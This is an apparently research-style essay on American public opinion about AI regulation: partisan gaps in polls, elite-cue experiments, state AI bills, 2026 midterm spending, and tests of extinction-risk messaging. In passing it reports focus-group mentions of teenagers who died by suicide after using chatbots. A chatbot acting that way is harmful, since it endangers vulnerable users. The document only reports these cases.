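The parties are further apart when they judge the government's record. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). Shawn Patterson Jr., a research analyst at the centre, said that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", and majorities of both parties did want more. But the 24-point gap is large, and it is very unlikely to be chance, because the survey used a probability-based panel and included more than 500 people from each party.

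The gap hardly changed when the centre surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports figures of 80% for Democrats and 58% for Republicans. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports on an October telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. In that poll, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more instead of letting companies regulate themselves.

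Few Republicans want less regulation, though. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the government had done too much. Republicans were more likely to think it had done about the right amount (39%, compared with 14% of Democrats). As with the question about the pace of AI, some of these answers may partly reflect views of Trump.

*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports an older survey, from April 2025, in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. It describes the parties as "of one mind", partly because party had no significant effect after controlling for ideology, race, age, income and other characteristics. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of what separates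 the parties and can make a gap like this seem to disappear. The analysis helps to explain the 12-point gap, but a speaker will still find less support among Republicans than among Democrats.

### Safety against competition with China

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research told 2,702 registered voters that stricter AI rules might give China the lead over the United States, as opponents of such rules often argue. A majority still preferred stricter rules, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favoured it than opposed it.

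Swartz gives no percentages for the parties. In a Change Research survey from March 2025, majorities in every party preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. The weaker description of Republican opinion in 2026 could mean that Republican support for regulation had fallen, or that naming China makes the drawback seem greater. A majority of voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress, so people who choose safety may still care about the race.

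Trump's voters disagree about this trade-off, which an average for all Republicans would hide. According to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), a news story from May, 54% of Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if China develops it faster. Among those who do identify with MAGA, 42% favor safety and 42% favor beating China.

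The threat of losing the lead may also matter little to people who don't think America has one. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 12% of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in AI (17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats), while 36% thought China was ahead. Someone who believes China is already winning might accept stricter rules because there is no lead to lose, or reject them because the United States needs to catch up. Answers to the Change Research question can't show how common each reaction is.

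Some poll questions about cooperation with other countries divide the parties more than questions about domestic rules do. In the Fox News poll that Balara describes, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. AIPI asked about shared safety standards, compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and gave arguments on both sides. Support was 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans. The Program for Public Consultation asked about international treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs and found large majorities of both parties in favour. Republicans probably like the principle of acting independently, even when they support a particular treaty.

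### How the parties can worry differently and want the same rules

People who are only slightly worried can still want a precaution. On a hypothetical scale of worry from 0 to 10, everyone above 2 might want an off switch and everyone above 6 might want a ban. If most Republicans were at 5 and most Democrats at 7, nearly everyone would support the off switch, but the parties would split over the ban. AIPI's results fit this pattern, with the parties 5 points apart on the off switch and 17 points apart when the choice was between a ban and no regulation.

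The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results also show that worry about AI predicts support for regulation, though many optimists want more regulation too. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little. Among those who expected it to be very positive, 43% said the same, although this group included only 84 people.

Republicans and Democrats may also support the same rule for different reasons. In AIPI's survey, Republicans showed more support than Democrats for export controls, national security testing and cybersecurity requirements, while Democrats showed more support for standards led by the government instead of by companies. A mandatory test for dangerous AI models could therefore appeal to a Republican as protection against China and to a Democrat as a restraint on powerful companies. This is an interpretation,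 since AIPI didn't ask people why they supported each policy.

The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that the parties were equally worried about AI but still held different views on regulation. It also reported that 47% of Americans had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, which could make even worried people less willing to support new rules.

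### How firm is the agreement?

Support for a policy depends heavily on the alternative offered. In AIPI's survey, 63% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. Among Republicans, the share fell from 56% to 18%. Support for a local ban on new data centres fell from 57% to 38% when AIPI offered data centres with AI rules as the alternative, even though it worded the ban identically. Citing the 63% as public support for a ban would therefore be misleading.

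Counterarguments probably reduce support too. When AIPI gave the views of supporters and critics before asking about a policy, 55% to 71% of respondents were in favour, compared with over 80% for policies it stated without arguments. The two sets of questions covered different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments.

People can also judge a specific case differently from the general idea. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many people were sceptical about AI in war. But when respondents were told that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, at a speed otherwise impossible, more supported this use than opposed it. The mention of speed may have made AI sound more useful. Voters could similarly support rules on military AI in principle but object to giving up a particular advantage.

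Few of these polls mention anything people might have to accept in return, such as higher prices, slower medical research or the loss of a useful product. The preference for safety looks weaker in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where people chose it over innovation about 61% of the time, than in the Fox News poll, where 80% put protecting the public first. The populations and questions differ, and careless answers pull the 61% towards 50%. But the experiment also made people weigh safety against other features of a proposal, which is closer to how they would judge a real law.

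Many Americans may not have heard a clear party position on AI yet. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any issue. The partisan gap was also smallest on AI, but most people side with their own party's politician when a question names two. On AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points, and the gap on prescription drug costs was only one point wider.

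Republican support has already persisted through some debate. The Georgia poll took place about two weeks after Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord for the companies to police themselves. Even then, 61% of Republican likely voters in the state said the government should do more. The newspaper gives no earlier figure for this question, so the accord may have lowered Republican support.

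## What happens when parties and politicians take sides on AI?

People who have no firm view on an issue often adopt the position of a party or leader they trust, which political scientists call following an elite cue. For example, a Republican who has never thought about state AI laws may oppose them after hearing that Donald Trump does. There is good evidence that this happens on other issues, but no published experiment appears to have tested it on AI policy, so it is unclear how far a party could move its supporters on AI.

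### How elite cues work

Trump has made both conservative and liberal statements about policy, which allowed political scientists to separate loyalty to him from loyalty to conservative ideas. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, many people moved towards the policy in both cases. If they had been following conservative principles, Trump's liberal statements shouldn't have persuaded them. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him.

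Party cues have less influence in some circumstances. In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay (2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*) found that giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* reports that cues move people less on issues they consider important, particularly when a cue contradicts what the party usually stands for. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), who studied foreign policy, argue that the effect also depends on how opinion is distributed beforehand, since a leader whose supporters already agree has few people left to persuade.

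It's hard to predict from this how much cues from parties and politicians would influence opinion on AI. Most people know little about AI policy, which should make them easier to sway. But AI matters more to voters than it used to, and most Republicans already want some rules, so a Republican leader who opposed all regulation would have to change their minds.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the effect of political endorsements directly with a simple experiment. They would describe an AI bill to all participants, tell a random third that Trump supports it, tell another third that Democratic leaders support it, and mention no endorsement to the rest.

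The closest study is probably *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke. They told Americans about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, then asked whether the development of powerful AI should be paused. The parties in this experiment use AI but take no position on how to regulate it, so people who wanted a pause after reading about the other party's deception may simply have been angry about the deception.

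DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive. This suggests that people care whether an AI system is biased against their party, but it doesn't show whether they would adopt their party's position on AI laws.

Other studies vary who delivers a message but leave out parties. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) attributed texts about AI's environmental impact to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative text lowered people's view of that impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and 30 when attributed to a journalist. A party leader might make more difference, since scientists and journalists don't show readers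 where their own party stands.

Ordinary polls can't show how much a politician's support for a policy changes people's views on AI. In a December 2025 poll by the progressive group Demand Progress (2025), 71% of Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. The question named Trump as one of the bill's main backers, but no comparison group saw it without his name. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested prominent people's statements about AI with the names removed, so it measured only the appeal of the words.

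Trends in opinion are suggestive at best. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, the Pew Research Center found that Democrats had caught up with Republicans in their concern about AI, and by 2026 they were more concerned. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that surveys Americans daily, found that Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. This suggests that people may favour a powerful new technology more when their own party is in charge. That could happen without any cue from party leaders, because people may trust their own side to control the technology.

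Comparisons between parties' supporters have a similar problem. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Green supporters in Germany and Democrats in the United States were more likely than other parties' supporters to want limits on what AI systems produce. It attributes this partly to signals from party leaders. But the pattern would look the same if people who already wanted limits had chosen those parties, or if the parties had adopted their voters' views.

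### What a politician's speech about AI does

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on political messages about AI, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The experiment used speeches by a fictional politician with no party.

They first tested what people knew, with a small payment for a correct answer. Only about 12% came close to the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. Asked how systems such as ChatGPT work, 24% chose the correct answer from three options, that they predict patterns. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so many people evidently had a wrong idea of how chatbots work, rather than no idea. Even so, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

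Battiston and colleagues then randomly assigned people to read one of three speeches or none:

- **Optimistic:** AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician will promote them.
- **Pessimistic:** they will destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", and the politician will protect workers.
- **Balanced:** the future is uncertain, and the politician will promote the technology and protect workers too.

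People had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

The table shows how many percentage points each speech added to or took away from those shares. The margins of error are about 2.5 points for the whole sample and 4 points for a single country.

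| Speech and outcome | All | US | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: wants intervention | −2.6 | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Balanced: wants intervention | +4.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 |
| Pessimistic: wants intervention | +6.7 | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 |
| Optimistic: would sign a petition | −3.0 | −5.1 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Balanced: would sign a petition | −3.5 | −5.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic: would sign a petition | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

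The pessimistic speech increased demand for intervention the most. It also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. But it didn't give people a clear idea of what politicians should do. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for education, redistribution and constraints on big technology companies.

Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology, which fits Coppock's finding that different groups' opinions tend to move in parallel. They also report no significant differences between countries, though the pessimistic speech increased demand for intervention by 8 points more in Italy than in Germany, with a margin of error of about 6 points. With nine such comparisons between countries, one difference that large could occur by chance.

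The speeches mostly moved people who initially held the opposite view. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic speech made optimists more worried about jobs. This is one reason Battiston and colleagues conclude that political messages about AI reduce polarisation.

Their other reason comes from an index based on the petitions, which multiplies the share of people at the optimistic extreme by the share at the pessimistic extreme, and then by four. The index equals 1 if people split evenly between the extremes and 0 if nobody is at one of them. By this measure, polarisation fell by 0.095 after the balanced speech and by 0.037 after the optimistic one, and rose slightly, by 0.013, after the pessimistic one.

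Polarisation in this sense has little to do with political parties. The index would be zero if everyone were pessimistic, and it could fall while Democrats and Republicans moved apart. The speeches named no party, so the experiment can't show what would happen if Trump gave one and a leading Democrat gave another. Coppock expects the two parties' supporters to move in opposite directions under those conditions.

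### Does politicising AI put people off acting?

The optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign a petition, but the pessimistic speech did not, so the title's claim that "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential" is too broad. The pessimistic speech had an estimated effect of +0.8 points, with a margin of error from about -2 to +3. Someone warning the public about AI would sound most like the pessimistic politician, so the result gives them little reason to fear that speaking up will discourage people.

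It's also unsurprising that the optimistic speech made people less willing to sign a petition. Most of the drop came from fewer people choosing the pessimistic one. More surprisingly, the balanced speech increased demand for intervention but reduced willingness to sign. Perhaps hearing that the future is uncertain makes people want politicians to deal with the problem but leaves them unsure what to ask for.

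Willingness to sign fell by a statistically significant amount only in the United States. The estimates for Germany and Italy are also negative, but they are too imprecise to show that those countries differ from the United States. Among people who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the speech, the falls after the optimistic and balanced speeches were roughly twice as large, at more than 6 points. This supports the finding for those two speeches, though careful readers may differ from everyone else in other ways.

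People's stated intentions were also a poor guide to what they did. About 43% of the sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. The polling company didn't allow a Change.org link next to the question, so the link came at the end of the survey, which probably lost some people. Signing publicly with your own name is also a bigger step than ticking a box. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but most Americans will never take a paid survey that ends with a link to the petition.

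The researchers couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the speeches people had read, so their conclusion about mobilisation depends on stated intentions. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

The speeches also had no lasting effect on policy views. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no remaining differences between the groups. A quarter of respondents said they had looked up a political leader's position on AI or automation, even though the parties had given few cues by then.

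### How a new issue becomes partisan

Politicians also need time to work out which side of a new issue their party is on. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) by surveying US state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and conducting case studies of four AI laws.

At the time, 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI straight away, with no significant difference between the parties. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators emailed had responded, about 43 of them Democrats, so the margin of error on a difference between the parties is around 18 points. The parties did differ widely on other questions. Formal government regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

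Jacobson and colleagues use the laws they studied to show that four things can turn an AI bill into a party fight: how its supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into.

In 2019, an Idaho Republican sponsored a bill on software used to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. When other legislators disputed that there was any racial bias to correct, the sponsor dropped that requirement and concentrated on letting the public inspect how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously. The bill also had help from the bail industry, which stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more people.

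In Illinois, by contrast, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to assess video interviews, but two years later a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity.

Colorado had a party-line vote and a bipartisan vote on AI bills within a year. In 2021, the parties split completely over a bill on discrimination in AI-based insurance pricing, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. In 2022, a bill to restrict facial recognition won Republican votes, even though it was tougher than the 2021 bill. Six academics supported it, the industry was poorly organised, and the bill covered schools as well as the police, so it didn't look like another argument about crime.

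Jacobson and colleagues call this choice of policy area "subsystem shopping". A sponsor can present the same technology as a matter of privacy, race, crime or education, and each framing attracts different supporters and opponents. Once a bill becomes part of an existing party dispute, legislators know how to vote without learning much about AI. Voters can then do the same by following their party.

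The agreement may have been shallow from the start. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some Republicans accepted weak rules to prevent stronger ones, while some Democrats accepted them as a first step. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, found that Republicans were less supportive of AI regulation in general and of specific measures such as checking hiring software for bias and taxing companies' use of robots. Beliefs about AI and jobs may also be following party lines, according to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

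The four laws are a small sample, and Jacobson and colleagues chose only bills that passed, so the sample can't show how often party conflict stops a bill from passing. None of the laws concerned extinction or loss of control. Those dangers don't clearly fit into an existing dispute between the parties, which could make it easier to keep them bipartisan. They could still become partisan if one party's donors or leaders became closely identified with the companies building AI.

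### Republicans divide over state AI laws

By the end of 2025, Trump clearly supported preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws that summer, but it failed after other Republicans withdrew their support. The Daily Herald reports that Trump's administration then urged Congress to try again, even if that meant adding preemption to a defence bill.

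Most Trump voters did not share his support for preemption. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, 43% of them opposed including preemption in the defence bill, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%. If every unsure Trump voter had adopted Trump's position, support among his voters would have reached 57%, so a strong cue from him could still have produced a majority. But the poll doesn't show how many Trump voters knew his position.

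Republican voters were also hearing different positions from different Republicans, so they had no single party line to follow. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed preemption and proposed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI plan, told Politico in May 2026 that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

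Even so, in a poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured some Republicans. If so, he may have made them like AI more without persuading them to leave it unregulated.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Battiston and colleagues found that AI hardly featured in party leaders' Facebook posts up to November 2025 or in the main parties' latest election programmes. They argued that politicians had little to gain from raising it, but a year later many candidates were campaigning on it.

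Money from the AI industry went to both sides of the argument. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a group backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others who want light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. The AI company Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

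Voters elected at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates and 10 of Public First's 17. These totals are weak evidence of public opinion, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It did badly in competitive races. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Republicans the group supported lost House races in North Carolina and Montana. Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina despite $4.8 million from two committees linked to the industry. But spending against regulation succeeded in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million in his support.

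Democrats won the House, and several of the winning candidates had attacked technology companies or data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry, but also notes that the national mood strongly favoured Democrats. That mood would have helped candidates who never mentioned AI too, so we can't tell from these victories how many votes the issue won.

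Exit polls show that voters were worried about AI. Two-thirds told NBC that it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The 56% figure is hard to interpret. It combines AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity prices or noise, and voters tend to agree that an issue matters when asked about it by name. It also doesn't show which party the issue helped.

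### Which party do voters trust on AI?

The Democrats' victory doesn't show that voters trust them more on AI. The closest evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's question comparing Trump with Kamala Harris, and answers to it split sharply by party. People's feelings about the two politicians probably shaped many of those answers, so the question is a poor measure of trust in the parties on AI.

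A candidate's party was not a reliable guide to their position on AI in 2026 either. Leading the Future ran separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. Public First also supported candidates from both parties, though UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that it had more success with Democrats. Guardrails Alliance, another group critical of the industry, campaigned against a Democratic congressman in California and a Republican candidate in Montana, and both lost.

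That could change quickly now that Democrats control the House. After the election, Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". If Democrats keep describing AI in those terms and Republican leaders defend the companies, voters will have a much clearer cue from the parties than they had in 2026. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose industry-backed candidates.

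## Do warnings of extinction persuade people less than warnings about jobs and children?

There is little evidence that warnings of extinction raise concern about AI less than warnings about jobs or children do. Americans who compare the warnings tend to rank jobs and children first and extinction last, but these rankings don't measure how much each warning changes people's minds. Studies that measure opinions after a warning of extinction mostly find a small rise in concern.

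### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The ranking comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which argues that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of extinction. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 MaxDiff questions, each showing four messages chosen at random.

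Jobs messages scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons messages scored modestly. People were more likely to pick the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last.

Existential risk messages came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says they did worst "across all demographics". Inequality messages did relatively well with people aged 25 to 34, and weapons messages did better with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

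Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the overall ranking of these 18 messages is probably accurate. It's less clear that three messages can represent a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored better or worse. Seismic would need to test more messages to find out, since adding respondents wouldn't help.

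A message can also come last in a MaxDiff ranking and still persuade people, because the ranking is only relative. Suppose a jobs message would raise concern by 9 percentage points, a message about children by 8 and an extinction message by 7. The extinction message would probably rank last, as it would if the effects were 2, 1 and 0. Seismic's test didn't measure how the messages changed people's views, so it can't distinguish these cases.

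Jobs may also be a weaker theme for campaigners than the ranking suggests. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position, so a warning about jobs might lead someone to sign up for a course instead of writing to a senator.

### The audiences that Seismic recommends

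Seismic also tried to identify whom to address by surveying about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. People ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. But 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment, according to the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). A Swedish follow-up by Futurion (2026) found that Swedes viewed AI's impact more negatively than people in the five original countries, and that a larger share worried about unemployment.

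Seismic sorted its respondents into 20 segments as follows:

1. Respondents read 15 pairs of opposing statements and placed themselves on a scale between the two statements in each pair.
2. Seismic used principal component analysis to combine answers that tended to go together into a smaller set of uncorrelated scores. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation.
3. It then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each cluster, and Seismic assigned people to their most likely one.
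4. It chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, *k* log *n* − 2 log *L*. Here *L* measures how well the model fits, *k* is the number of values the model has to estimate, and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower result is better, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit by enough to justify the added complexity.

This method can find clusters even when attitudes vary smoothly across the population, because several bell curves often fit a lopsided distribution better than one. So the 20 segments may be a convenient way to describe the public, with no sharp boundaries between them.

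*From Catastrophic to Concrete* focuses on two segments. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and mostly have mid-level white-collar jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians" are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe, but 60% think AI isn't regulated enough, the highest share of any segment.

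The paper calls both groups "particularly receptive" to messages about everyday harms, but it doesn't report how any message changed their views. Seismic chose five segments, including these two, because they were more concerned about aspects of AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it, and because they were more likely to take civic action. Choosing them this way makes sense for a campaign that needs signatures, since a worried person who already signs petitions may only need to be asked, but it doesn't show which people an argument would persuade.

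For the World Guardians, a warning about their own jobs also seems a poor fit. Their concerns include AI making decisions in warfare (57%) and in politics (54%), and they are almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

### Why might people resist warnings of extinction?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. It acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence for the first and third in the case of AI.

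The argument about death is based on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview. The paper infers that most people will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". But none of the studies it cites tests a warning about a shared danger that governments could prevent. They cover topics such as conversations in cancer care, reactions to people who violate cultural values, and attitudes to brands.

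Seismic's own results fit this explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, an obvious reminder of death, did better than those about inequality. Messages about children also did well, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The paper accepts that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion, and attributes this to the many people who still remembered the Second World War. If that's right, the lack of a familiar example is a bigger obstacle than the subject of death.

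Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a more direct test, an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk: a frightening one, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the danger, or a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

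People found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect but didn't eliminate it. That article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. Johanna urges caution because the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Each tone also had only one article, so other differences between the texts could have affected the results. Still, if people generally shut out frightening messages about extinction, one would expect the opposite results.

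There is better evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, but someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat each year will predict only sixfold growth. This could make it hard to believe that AI might improve itself very quickly. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), blog readers rated steps in the argument for AI risk from 1 to 10. Before reading any essay, they gave 7.3 to the idea that human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years, but only 4.8 to the idea that it would happen within one year. Still, someone can fear extinction without expecting such rapid change. The one-year score also rose to 5.2 after people read the essays, so their doubts weren't fixed.

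The argument about personal connection relies on the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. But people can remember a warning without believing it. Seismic found the strongest response to the jobs and children messages among people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. They may have been thinking of relatives or of society in general, so a danger doesn't have to threaten people personally to matter to them.

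A Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 Americans in April 2023 gives some support to the broader idea that everyday harms cause more worry than extinction. Daily worry about AI was linked more strongly to the belief that AI would do more harm than good than to the belief that it would cause extinction. This may be because people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, or simply because a question about overall harm covers every danger at once.

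Seismic also argues that warnings of extinction had received three years of publicity by 2025 without producing a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low, while searches about AI and suicide jumped that August after news of a teenager's death. But search data mostly reflect what is in the news, and Seismic itself calls them volatile.

Awareness of AI as an extinction risk has also grown since. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a series of surveys, each of about 300 Americans, that asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The latest rise exceeds its margin of error of about 7 points, although the sample came from an online panel and the measure is rough. Reuters/Ipsos polls that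 mentioned the danger in the question found almost no change between 2023 and 2026. Perhaps no more people are worried than before, but more people think of AI without being prompted.

### How much do warnings of extinction change people's minds?

Slate Star Codex used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them one of four long essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay as a placebo. Concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale among readers of the AI essays, who ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, more than Coppock found after ten days in his experiments on other political issues. But the participants were fans of a blog that often discussed AI, and about a third of them skipped the follow-up.

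News stories can raise concern too. For the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, 350 Americans answered questions before and after seeing one of seven articles or videos in April 2023. Average concern rose for every item, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants' estimates of the chance of extinction rose most, by 11 points, after a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Only 50 people saw each item, so the ranking of the items could easily change in a second test. There was also no control group, so some of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers wanted.

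AI Impacts found a much weaker effect from short arguments. In its main survey of 500 people, from 2024, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. More people raised their estimates than lowered them, but a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time if people were equally likely to do either.

| Study | Message | Comparison group | Change |
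|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Long essay | Placebo essay | Concern up 0.5 on a ten-point scale |
| Existential Risk Observatory | News article or video | None | Concern up 0.7 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Johanna | Frightening article | Control group | "Extremely high" risk 9%, against 2% |
| AI Impacts, main survey | Short argument | Argument about music | Estimated risk up 1.3 points |
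| Kestin and Soares | Talk and discussion | None | Estimated risk up 6.4 points |

The content of the argument may also matter. AI Impacts found that the most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because people have bad goals or gain access to catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a hostile new agent did less well, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. That appeal gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. A reader of the results pointed out that this may have led people who started with a higher number to lower it. Seismic also found that appeals to consensus were less effective than descriptions of the risk itself, at least for jobs and children.

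### What happens when people hear counterarguments?

AI Impacts included counterarguments in its small first round, and most of the people who changed their estimates lowered them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. In two later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose on average. AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the change.

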